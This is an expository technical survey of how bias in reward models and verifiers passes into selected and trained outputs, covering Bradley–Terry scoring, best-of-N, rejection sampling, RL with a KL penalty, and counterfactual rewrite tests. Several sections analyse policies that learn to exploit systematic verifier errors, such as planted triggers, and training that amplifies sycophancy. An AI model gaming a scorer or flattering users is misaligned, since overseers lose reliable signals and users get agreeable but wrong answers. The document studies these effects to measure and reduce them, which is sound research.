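# Bias in Learned Verifiers and Reward Models, and How It Passes into the Outputs They Select

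## How reward models and verifiers score and select outputs

Reward models and learned verifiers are models that score text written by other models. Companies that build chatbots rely on them because people cannot read and grade everything a chatbot writes during training. The scores help determine which answers users see, which answers go into the next batch of training data, and which habits training strengthens. If answers with some feature, such as length or flattery, are scored too highly, that feature becomes more common among the selected answers.

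The *generator* is the model that writes the answers (researchers call it the *policy* while they are training it). A *scorer* is anything that rates those answers. The *filtered outputs* are the answers that remain after a scorer has accepted, ranked or chosen among them.

### Learning a score from pairs

A *reward model* scores how good a response is with a single number. It learns from preference data, which annotators produce by reading a prompt with two responses and choosing the one they prefer. In the usual construction, described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers take an existing language model, attach a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into one number, and adjust the model until the numbers fit the annotators' choices. Annotators often also record how strongly they prefer the chosen response,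 but most developers discard this information and keep only the choice.

The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, links the scores to the choices. Write $r(x,A)$ for the score of response A to prompt $x$. Then the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that annotators will choose A about 73 times in 100. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the formula assigned to the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator chose A, this loss is 0.31 and the scores need little correction. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient that narrows the gap is about 2.7 times as large as the one that would have widened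 it if the annotator had chosen A.

Only the gap matters here. Add 100 to both scores and every prediction stays the same. The amount added can even differ from prompt to prompt, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out, so a score of 3 for a poem and 2 for some tax advice tells nobody which is the better piece of work. Quality doesn't appear in the formula either. Any feature that tends to accompany the winning response will lower the loss, whether or not it had anything to do with why the response won. (The winner need not even be correct. Sometimes both responses are wrong and the annotator picks the less bad one.)

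### Verifiers and judges

A *verifier* has the narrower task of judging whether an answer, or a step in it, is correct or acceptable. Its score often has to match a fact, while a reward model's score only has to match people's choices. Researchers blur this distinction by calling the two main kinds of verifier "outcome reward models" and "process reward models".

An outcome verifier learns from single solutions labeled right or wrong, rather than from pairs. It outputs the probability that a solution ends in the correct answer, usually at every token (a word or piece of a word), and developers combine these probabilities by taking, for example, their mean or minimum. Because the label depends only on the final answer, a solution that reaches the right answer through a mistake is still labeled right.

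A process verifier scores each step of the reasoning, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect. It can therefore catch a mistake in an individual step, but someone has to label every step in the training data. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes this labeling as laborious and expensive, and surveys attempts to derive step scores from outcome labels instead.

A *judge* is a general language model prompted to grade or compare outputs. Software then converts its written verdict into a label or a score. Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, an early chatbot benchmark, which instructs the judge to ignore the order of the two answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The prompt's writers evidently expected these biases, but the instruction may not remove them.

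Judge models now produce much of the preference data used to train reward models. For example, one of the two training sets in the benchmark paper *RewardBench 2* (2025) contains 270,000 pairs annotated by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Four uses of a score

The simplest way to use a reward model or verifier is to filter outputs. Developers set a minimum score, or use a verifier to label each output pass or fail, and discard the outputs that fail.

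*Best-of-N* means drawing N candidate answers to a prompt and giving the user the one with the highest score. It doesn't change the generator. Lambert connects related techniques to the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computing power on each query.

Developers also use scores to choose training data. In rejection sampling, they draw perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt, score them all, and train the generator further on the best, which can mean the top answer to each prompt or the top answers overall. In Lambert's toy example with five prompts and four answers each, the first rule keeps one answer per prompt, while the second keeps two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best answer scored only 0.6. The second rule compares scores between prompts, but a Bradley–Terry reward model isn't trained to make those scores comparable. If scores happen to run low for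 one kind of question, the second rule can drop that kind from the training data altogether.

Reinforcement learning uses the score most directly. The policy writes answers, the scorer grades them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. Left alone, this can end in repeated phrases or outright nonsense that happens to score highly, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The quantity to maximise is the average, over prompts, of

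$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and large when the policy often writes things that the starting model would hardly ever have written. The number $\beta$ sets how much this costs. A larger N in best-of-N or a smaller $\beta$ here means harder selection, and so more of whatever the scorer overpays.

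### Bias, noise and legitimate preference

*Scorer bias* is a systematic difference in score caused by a feature that does not change the quality being judged. If laying out an answer as a bulleted list reliably adds half a point to its score, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a 62 percent chance of being preferred to an equally good answer without the list, when it should have a 50 percent chance. The bias can run in either direction. *BiasReducer* (2026), a paper on correcting reward models, defines length bias as a preference for longer or shorter responses independent of their quality.

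Random error harms training much less than systematic error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier mistakes, calls an error random when its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on anything else about the question or response. An error is systematic when it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. If a verifier randomly accepts 10 percent of bad answers and rejects 10 percent of good ones, the training signal shrinks to about 80 percent of its size. This slows training, but the policy can't learn to trigger random errors as it can systematic ones.

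How much a systematic verifier error harms training depends on how consistently it occurs. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted rules in a verifier that made it accept wrong answers, including one triggered by the word "python". When this rule fired every time, training collapsed. When it fired 80 percent of the time, training was badly delayed but did not fully collapse. At 50 percent, the rule was still systematic but no longer worth exploiting, so the policy did not exploit it and learned almost normally. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) sums up the lesson of such experiments as being that the damage depends on the pattern of the errors, not their overall rate. A verifier's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how safe it is to train against.

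The condition that a bias "does not change the quality" is hard to apply to length, because a longer answer may be better for saying more. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) therefore splits quality into *desirability*, which covers properties such as consistency and toxicity and does not depend on length, and *information mass*, the amount a response tells the reader, which generally grows with length. Under this split, giving a longer answer a higher score is legitimate if the added length contains extra facts, but is a bias if it is padding.

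Length and correctness are fairly easy to separate in mathematics, because a correct solution stays correct when stretched to several times its length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) use school maths problems for this reason in *One Bias After Another*. They accept that length may have some effect on scores, but hold that wordiness alone should never make a wrong answer outscore a right one.

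*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement with the user as sycophancy only where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance, because agreeing with a true claim is correct.

Open-ended conversation has no such check on quality. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where the public compares chatbots, acknowledges that a vote for the longer, more confident or more emoji-laden answer is hard to distinguish from genuine preference. Lamparth and colleagues formally define a feature as spurious if the expected true quality does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other measured features are known. Even this definition can class length as relevant merely because length correlates with quality in the test data. Outside mathematics and a few similar domains, then, a comparison "at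 fixed quality" depends on a researcher's judgement about what quality is, which others can reasonably dispute.

*Residual bias* is the scorer bias that remains after training, data cleaning or an attempted correction. It is common even in good reward models. Fein and colleagues tested five, including one that led a standard leaderboard at the time, and found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, even though the developers of several had curated their training data specifically to reduce wordiness.

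### Where the bias comes from

Part of a reward model's bias comes from the habits of annotators. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used a public dataset in which 1,396 people first said what they valued in an AI's answers (factuality, creativity, safety and so on) and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not asked about, tracked the ratings at least as closely as text measures of the qualities it did ask about. People may still have judged their own priorities correctly, because the text measures were crude and participants who prioritised a quality gave higher ratings to models that *other* participants perceived as strong on it. But a reward model learns only from the text and the ratings, where the surface features are easy to detect.

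Annotators' preference for agreeable responses is weaker than its reputation suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response to the less agreeable one than the reverse. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where crowdworkers play the user, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three, and the margin was often largest where agreeing was appropriate. But on moral and interpersonal claims that the researchers' grader had marked as invalid, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against it. Some pools of annotators therefore reward flattery under some instructions, but the results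 do not support a general claim that people like it.

Some biases in human votes have nothing to do with the text. *compar:IA* warns that a fast reply may seem more fluent or reliable than a slow one. A reward model's input does not include the delay, so if one chatbot wins votes by being quick, training can teach the reward model to favor whatever is distinctive in how that chatbot writes.

Preference data can also produce a bias by accident, even when every annotator has chosen well. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a widely used training collection. When only one of the two responses had a list-like structure, annotators chose it 65.5 percent of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4 percent of the time. The lists may have suited those questions, but the reward model still learns from the imbalance and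 may then score lists higher where prose would serve better. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the same possibility for agreement. If a dataset is full of true claims, annotators are right to prefer responses that agree with them, but the reward model can still learn to score agreement highly in general. More data of the same kind won't resolve the ambiguity, because many different scoring rules fit the same choices.

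A reward model's scores also depend on the pretrained language model it is built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models with different base models favour different values even when trained on identical preference data.

### The answers on the test and the answers in use

Suppose a shop buys used bicycles and prices them by how clean the chain is. Its old records support this rule, because people who clean their chains tend to look after the rest of the bicycle. Once sellers learn the rule, they start cleaning the chains of bicycles with bent frames, and the shop overpays for them. Checking the rule against the old records won't reveal the problem, because those records predate the change in sellers' behavior.

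Lamparth and colleagues distinguish the *audit distribution*, the fixed set of prompts and responses used to test a scorer, from the *policy-induced distribution*, the responses a generator produces after being optimised against that scorer. They note that standard reward-model benchmarks test on responses that do not come from the generator in question. How much the two distributions differ depends on how strongly the scorer's user selects for high scores. Reinforcement learning typically moves a model much further from its starting point than best-of-N does.

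Lambert recounts an early experiment at Anthropic that showed the drift. Researchers split a preference dataset in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then optimised a policy against the first model and used the second only for monitoring. Both scores rose together at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. Both halves came from the same pool of preference data, so this check would miss a bias common to both models, because it would raise both scores together.

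## Theory: how selection passes a scorer's bias into the outputs

A small bias in a scorer can have a small effect on the outputs or dominate them completely. The size of the effect depends on how many candidates there are, how much they differ, and how often developers repeat the selection. Simple models show why, and several use only the arithmetic of odds.

### Accepting and rejecting

Suppose a generator writes half its answers as lists and half as prose, and the two kinds are equally good. A filter accepts 60 percent of the lists and 40 percent of the prose. Out of 1,000 answers, 300 lists and 200 prose answers pass, so lists now make up 60 percent of the output. In general,

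$$\frac{\text{lists after}}{\text{prose after}} = \frac{\text{lists before}}{\text{prose before}} \times \frac{\text{acceptance rate of lists}}{\text{acceptance rate of prose}}.$$

Here the odds go from 1 to 1.5. The size of the shift depends on the ratio of the two rates, not the gap between them. With the same 20-point gap, lists end up at 56 percent of the outputs kept by a lenient filter (95 percent against 75) and 83 percent of those kept by a strict one (25 percent against 5). Developers who make the filter stricter to get cleaner training data may therefore strengthen a bias without changing the scorer.

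Suppose the developers now retrain the generator until its mix of styles matches the filtered set, then filter again with the same scorer. Each round multiplies the odds of a list by 1.5. Lists make up 60 percent of the output after one round, 69 percent after two, 77 percent after three and 98 percent after ten, but the answers are no better than at the start.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar loop, in which people pick one of K images from a generator and the next generator trains on the picks. It assumes that people pick an image with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the image's score. As K grows very large, each round multiplies the probability of every image by $e^{r}$ and rescales the total to 1. Running $t$ rounds then has the same result as one run of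 reinforcement learning with the KL penalty set to $\beta = 1/t$. Each extra round has the same effect as weakening the penalty, and the loop ends with only top-scoring images, however small the differences in score.

A small K slows this down, because one round can multiply an output's probability by at most K. Fresh data can stop it. In the list-and-prose example, lists settle at about 59 percent if half of each round's training data comes from the original, evenly split pool. Ferbach and colleagues prove that their loop also stays within a fixed distance of the original data if the curated share is small enough for the K in use.

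Retraining brings no benefit in the list-and-prose example, which makes the bias easy to notice. Usually a filter also removes real mistakes. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this case for linear regression, where the goal is to learn a list of coefficients, $\theta^\star$. The verifier has its own slightly wrong list, $\theta_c$, and accepts data points that lie close enough to what $\theta_c$ predicts. Each round, the current model generates data, the verifier discards some of it, and the researchers fit the next model to the rest.

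This filtering removes outliers, which lowers the variance of the estimate but biases it towards $\theta_c$. Early on, the drop in variance can outweigh the added bias, so the model improves. But with enough data in each round, the model eventually converges to $\theta_c$ and inherits its errors. A stricter verifier makes the model converge sooner, but to the same point.

The researchers also saw the early part of this pattern outside linear regression. They trained an image generator on 500 pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times, each time on the tenth of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. The generator improved quickly and then plateaued with a strong verifier, but it plateaued early or got worse with weaker ones. Checking only the first few rounds with a strong verifier would therefore show the gains but miss the plateau.

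### Right and wrong answers

The same rule about odds covers correctness. Let $p$ be the share of a generator's answers to some question that are correct. Let $t$ be the verifier's true positive rate (the share of correct answers that it accepts) and $f$ its false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that it accepts). The *precision*, meaning the share of accepted answers that really are correct, is

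$$\text{precision} = \frac{tp}{tp + f(1-p)}.$$

Suppose a verifier accepts 90 percent of correct answers ($t = 0.9$) and 10 percent of wrong ones ($f = 0.1$). Its acceptance of an answer multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by $t/f = 9$. On a question the generator gets right 20 percent of the time, precision is 69 percent. On a question the generator gets right 1 percent of the time, the same verifier's precision is 8 percent, so eleven of every twelve accepted answers are wrong. To reach 90 percent precision on the harder question with the same $t$, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent.

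Developers building training data often keep sampling answers to a question until one passes the verifier. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, point out that the questions added by a larger sampling budget are the ones on which the generator kept failing. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5 percent of wrong ones, and the observed pass rate is the true probability of passing. If one answer in two passes, about 5 percent of the passing answers are wrong. If one in eight passes, 37 percent are wrong, and if one in sixteen passes, 79 percent are. At one in twenty, the pass rate equals the false positive rate, so every passing answer is wrong. Rao and colleagues prove that the expected share of false positives rises with the number of attempts needed, and their human graders also found a rise in real training data.

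Best-of-N with an accept-or-reject verifier has a simple exact formula, which Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives. The system draws N candidates, submits a random one of those that the verifier accepts, and submits nothing if it accepts none. Write $a = tp$ for the chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and $s = tp + f(1-p)$ for the chance that it is accepted at all. Then the chance of submitting a correct answer is

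$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right).$$

We can see why by putting the candidates in a random order and submitting the first one that passes. The chance that at least one passes is $1-(1-s)^N$. The first to pass is correct with probability $a/s$, which is the precision, because the order doesn't depend on correctness. The success rate is the product of these two probabilities. As $N$ grows, the first probability approaches 1, so the success rate levels off at the precision.

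On the 20 percent question, success is 18 percent with one sample, 48 percent with four and 69 percent with sixteen, which is within a point of the ceiling. The sixteen samples contain a correct answer 97 percent of the time. The gap is larger on the 1 percent question, where a pool of 100 contains a correct answer 63 percent of the time but the system submits one only 8 percent of the time.

The other 92 percent of submissions are wrong. With a single sample, the same system would have submitted a wrong answer about 10 percent of the time and mostly submitted nothing, which is often better. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) likewise points out that, for reward models with an acceptance threshold, the chance of a false acceptance on hard prompts rises with N. If a wrong answer does harm, as buggy code that passes its tests does, more sampling can make a system worse. *The Limits of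 Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) shows that when the harm is large enough relative to the benefit of a correct answer, the best number of samples is zero.

Iyengar also shows that false positives can lower the success rate by at most N times the average false positive rate, where N is the number of samples, so this limit is lower when a system draws fewer samples. If the average false positive rate is 0.1 percent, a system drawing ten samples loses at most one percentage point.

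### Why a bad filter can still teach

Training can still work when the verifier's precision is only 8 percent, because the verifier has raised the odds of a correct answer from 1:99 to 1:11. If developers retrain the model on the accepted answers and repeat the process, and if the verifier's error rates stay the same, the share of correct answers rises from 1 percent to 8, 45 and then 88 percent in three rounds.

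Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found the same division in a model of reinforcement learning. They studied GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to one prompt and rewards each according to how far its score lies above or below the group's average. Let $b$ be the share of bad answers, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Under random verifier errors,

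$$\frac{db}{d\tau} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2, \qquad J = t - f,$$

where $\tau$ is training time. The sign of $J$ decides the direction. If the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, bad answers die out. If it accepts both equally often, training goes nowhere, and if $J$ is negative, bad answers take over. Within the range where learning works, noise affects how long it takes and not where it ends. The factor $(1-b)^2$ makes learning extremely slow on questions the policy almost never answers correctly, and a policy with no correct answers at all never starts.

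The researchers tested this by training a small model on Python problems while randomly flipping some of the rewards, and accuracy rose or fell with the sign of $J$, as predicted. The results gave less support to the symmetry between the two kinds of error. *Checking the Checkers* notes that at $J = 0.3$, the model scored 14.6 when the noise was mostly false positives and 16.0 when it was mostly false negatives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. So the loss in accuracy depends on which mistakes the verifier makes as well as on $J$.

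The analysis so far assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Consider a case where 1 answer in 100 is correct and another 1 in 100 is wrong but uses a trick, such as a particular format, that gets it accepted 95 percent of the time. If the verifier accepts the remaining wrong answers 9.1 percent of the time, the overall false positive rate is still 10 percent, and every other aggregate figure is also unchanged. With repeated filtering and retraining, accuracy climbs from 1 percent to 44 percent by the fourth round, because ordinary wrong answers disappear. It then falls to 37 percent after ten rounds and 25 percent after twenty, because correct answers pass only 90 percent of the time and answers using the trick gradually replace them. Early tests would have shown an accurate verifier and a large improvement in the generator.

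### Picking the highest score

Ranking has no acceptance rates, so it needs a different model. Give each candidate a quality and a feature that has nothing to do with quality, both drawn from normal distributions with standard deviation 1. Let the scorer compute

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + 0.5 \times \text{feature}.$$

The scores have variance $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, and the correlation between feature and score is $0.5/\sqrt{1.25} = 0.447$. Best-of-16 therefore raises the feature by $0.447 \times 1.766$, or about 0.79 standard deviations. Quality rises by 1.58, compared with 1.77 for a scorer without the bias. At this point the bias seems tolerable, since it reduces the gain in quality by only about a tenth.

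But suppose the candidates are more alike, so that quality has a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1. For a bias of size $b$, a spread in quality of $\sigma_q$, and $e_N$ for the average height of the largest of N standard normal draws, the rise in the feature is

$$e_N \times \frac{b}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + b^2}}.$$

With $\sigma_q = 0.2$ this comes to about 1.64 standard deviations, more than twice as much as before, although the scorer is the same. The gain in quality is 0.13, compared with 0.35 for an unbiased scorer, so the bias removes more than 60 percent of the possible gain. The feature accounted for 20 percent of the variance in scores in the varied pool, and it accounts for 86 percent in the uniform pool. When candidates differ little in quality, selection depends mostly on whatever else affects their scores.

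In practice, best-of-N is probably closer to the uniform pool, since the candidates usually come from one generator answering one prompt. Benchmarks may be closer to the varied pool if they pair good answers with clearly worse ones. In this example, the scorer rates the better of two random candidates higher 85 percent of the time in the varied pool and 62 percent of the time in the uniform pool. A developer who sees only the 85 percent figure will expect much better results from best-of-N than they get.

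*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a version of this result that holds for any distribution of scores, not only the normal. Let $U$ be a candidate's rank in the pool, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Best-of-N multiplies the chance of seeing that candidate by $N U^{N-1}$. For N = 16, a candidate better than 99 percent of the pool becomes almost 14 times as common, one at the 90th percentile becomes about 3 times as common, and one in the middle practically disappears. The change in the average of any feature $g$ is $N$ times the covariance of $g$ with $U^{N-1}$. Selection therefore spreads features that are more common among the very highest-scoring candidates than in the pool as a whole, and these may differ from the features that raise the score on average.

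If 1 percent of answers are wrong but use some phrase that always earns the top score, best-of-16 submits such an answer 15 percent of the time, and best-of-100 does so 63 percent of the time. Iyengar proves that, in general, the success rate under top-score selection converges to the share of correct answers at the very top of the score range as the number of samples grows, and the scorer's accuracy lower down stops mattering.

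### Training against the score

For a single prompt, the trade-off between score and KL penalty in reinforcement learning has an exact solution:

$$\pi^\star(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

We can check this by writing the quantity to maximise in terms of $\pi^\star$, which gives $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^\star)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy $\pi$, and the second is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^\star$ and negative otherwise.

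Training therefore multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{\text{score gap}/\beta}$. If a list scores half a point higher than equally good prose, and the starting model writes each half the time, training produces 62 percent lists at $\beta = 1$ and over 99 percent at $\beta = 0.1$. As Lamparth and colleagues note, doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. So two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still produce different policies. Best-of-N isn't affected by the size of the score gaps, because it uses only the ranking.

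The effect on a feature follows in two lines. Let $g$ be any measurable property of an answer, such as its length. Its average after training is $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z$. Subtracting its average before training leaves the exact rule that Shapira and colleagues prove:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(g,\, r)}{\beta}.$$

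The approximation holds when $\beta$ is large (gentle training). Under it, each feature shifts in proportion to its covariance with the score. In the quality-plus-feature example with $\beta = 1$, the feature rises by 0.5 in both pools, while quality rises by 1 in the varied pool and by only 0.04 in the uniform one. GRPO in its usual form makes this worse because it divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. When a prompt's answers all score nearly the same, this division magnifies small differences, much as a smaller $\beta$ would.

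For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance equals the feature's frequency times how much answers with it outscore the average. This agrees with the experiments on planted verifier errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the loss of accuracy in those experiments tracked the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by its scoring advantage.

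A given bonus also changes a feature's frequency less when the starting model almost never or almost always shows that feature. For example, if the same bonus multiplies the odds of two features by $e$, a stylistic habit present in 50 percent of answers rises to 73 percent, while a correct solution to a hard question, present in 1 percent of answers, rises to only 2.7 percent.

### Features that spread without a bias, and biases that don't show

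The covariance rule applies regardless of why a feature correlates with the score. Even if a scorer gives no weight to length, training will increase length if longer answers from the starting model are more often correct, because length then has a positive covariance with the score. With a correlation of 0.3 between length and quality, best-of-16 selection by a perfect judge of quality raises length by about half a standard deviation.

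Ferbach and colleagues gave an example using a generator of small pictures in ten classes, such as planes and cats. They scored each picture by a classifier's confidence in whatever class it assigned. The score favored no class by design, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Over repeated rounds of selection and retraining, the class shares grew increasingly unequal. When the researchers mixed in real pictures, the shares stayed roughly even and the average score still rose.

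GRPO may narrow a policy's style even when the verifier is perfect and the styles are equally correct. In the model of Rad and colleagues, the correct solution that is most common at the start eventually displaces the other correct ones. The policy samples it more often, so it receives more updates, and each update makes it more common still. By contrast, plain filtering and retraining keeps the ratio of two styles unchanged if the filter accepts them equally often.

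A rise in some feature after training is thus weak evidence of scorer bias, and the absence of a rise is weak evidence that the scorer is unbiased. Consider again the scorer that adds 0.5 times the feature, this time with a feature that has a correlation of –0.5 with quality. The feature's covariance with the score is $-0.5 + 0.5 = 0$, so gentle training leaves the feature unchanged. An unbiased scorer would have made the feature rarer and raised quality by a third more, but someone comparing the outputs before and after training would see no change in the feature.

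The rule also shows how a correction can push the problem elsewhere. Subtract a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of length from the score. The covariance of some other feature $h$, say confident wording, with the new score is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h, r) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, \text{length}).$$

If confident answers tend to be short, the last covariance is negative, and penalising length makes confident answers more common. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution* and prove that no test confined to a fixed audit distribution can distinguish this substitution from a real fix.

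### From a preference for agreement to more sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues developed the covariance rule to explain why training on human preferences can make models more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which a user states something false, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct them. Gentle training increases agreement if the agreeing answers score higher on average. They then ask what the annotators must have preferred for those answers to score higher.

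A Bradley–Terry reward model can favour correction on average even when annotators choose the agreeing answer in most comparisons, because it converts preferences into log-odds, which are much larger for near-unanimous choices than for mild ones. Suppose annotators choose agreement 60 percent of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth, where the error is glaring. They favour agreement in 54 percent of choices overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative ($0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60 = -0.09$), so the average score favours correction. This assumes that some set of scores can reproduce the annotators' preferences exactly. If none can, the preference for agreement must exceed the model's fitting error before we can safely conclude that the average score favours agreement.

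Stronger training, meaning a smaller $\beta$, can reverse the direction of the shift. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, and agreeing answers score 0 except for 1 in 100 that is charming enough to score 6. The average score is then 1 for correcting answers and 0.06 for agreeing ones. Starting from an even split, training with $\beta = 2$ lowers agreement to 42 percent, as the averages suggest. Training with $\beta = 1$ raises it to 65 percent, because the exponential gives the few charming answers an enormous weight. A developer who tested at $\beta = 2$ and then trained at $\beta = 1$ would therefore increase agreement, even though the test had shown it falling.

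Tests with public reward models support the direction of the basic prediction, but they don't establish how large the effect would be in a deployed chatbot. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts containing a user's mistake, answers that agreed with the mistake had the higher average score. Best-of-N made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

### What the models take for granted

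The formulas for precision and best-of-N assume fixed error rates, but real error rates vary. Iyengar found that those of language-model judges change with question difficulty. On a set of graduate-level science questions, a forecast based on average rates was about twice the actual benefit of extra judging. Wrong answers from stronger generators also tend to pass fixed tests more often, so an error rate measured on one generator may be too low for a stronger one.

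The calculation also assumes, for convenience, that the candidates are independent. If ten of sixteen candidates are near copies of one another, selection is much weaker than it would be among sixteen independent ones, and the calculated shifts are too large. Assuming a normal distribution can make them too small, because it has few extreme values. A real reward model may give very high scores to a few strange answers, and a large N makes it more likely that one of them is sampled and selected.

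The exponential formula describes a perfect optimiser that solves each prompt separately. Shapira and colleagues also assume unlimited preference data. A real policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit that scores well on coding questions could also appear in answers about grief, where the formula would not predict it. Training also stops before reaching the optimum. *Checking the Checkers* finds that GRPO-style training has a theory for random errors but no comparable one for errors that a policy can learn to trigger, and calls this the largest gap in the field.

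Most importantly, the theory takes the size of the bias as an input. In the worked examples here, a feature is worth 0.5 points and two styles are equally good by assumption. A real reward model's score does not show how much of it reflects quality and how much reflects other things. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces a systematic shift in raters' choices through the reward model and into the odds of a policy's answers, but acknowledges that the magnitude in actual systems has not been measured.

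## Counterfactual tests: changing one feature and comparing the scores

The worked examples so far assumed that a scorer adds half a point for some feature. To measure how much a real scorer adds, researchers change only that feature in a response and compare the scores of the two versions, called a *counterfactual pair*.

Comparing the average scores of existing responses with and without a feature is easier than running a counterfactual test, but it can mislead, as *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains. Suppose the negative film reviews in a collection contain more typos than the positive ones. A reward model that penalises typos and ignores mood will score the positive reviews higher on average, so the comparison will wrongly suggest that the model rewards a positive mood.

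Write $Y(1)$ for a response with the feature and $Y(0)$ for the same response without it. The quantity to estimate is the average treatment effect,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(X, Y(1)) - r(X, Y(0))\big],$$

where $X$ is the prompt. If the two versions really differ in nothing else, the feature must have caused the difference in score. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it covers only the feature that the researchers edited and the kinds of prompt they tested. The direction of the edit can matter too, since adding a feature to responses that lack it may change the score by a different amount than removing it from responses that have it.

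### Rewriting twice

Researchers usually ask a language model to write the pairs, with an instruction such as "make this review negative and change nothing else". The model tends to change other things anyway. For instance, GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever edit the researchers request.

Reber and colleagues illustrate the problem with a misspelled film review that starts with a vowel and scores –7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the spelling, and the score rose to –5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to start with a vowel again, and this version also scored –5.6. Because neither rewrite has typos, comparing the two correctly shows that the first letter makes no difference.

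In general, let $q$ be the score of a response without the feature, $\tau$ the effect of the feature, and $c$ the effect of the rewriter's unrequested changes. An original with the feature scores $q + \tau$, its rewrite scores $q + c$, and the rewrite of the rewrite scores $q + \tau + c$. Then

$$\text{original} - \text{rewrite} = \tau - c, \qquad \text{second rewrite} - \text{first rewrite} = \tau.$$

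To check that this works, the researchers added typos to reviews that started with a vowel. As they misspelled more of the words, the estimated penalty for starting with a vowel grew when they compared averages or rewrote once, but stayed near zero when they rewrote twice.

The cancellation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter makes the same unrequested changes, on average, in both directions. Typo correction satisfies this, but edits to length may not, because a rewriter may add facts when it lengthens a response and delete them when it shortens one. A second rewrite won't cancel that difference. The second is that the unrequested changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. If a reward model penalises jargon only in badly spelled text, a test on text that GPT-4o has cleaned up will miss the penalty.

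With public reward models, comparing average scores gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than rewriting twice did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. That is too strong as a general claim, because other experiments with edited pairs do find length effects. But the result does mean that a correlation between length and score is weak evidence of a bias.

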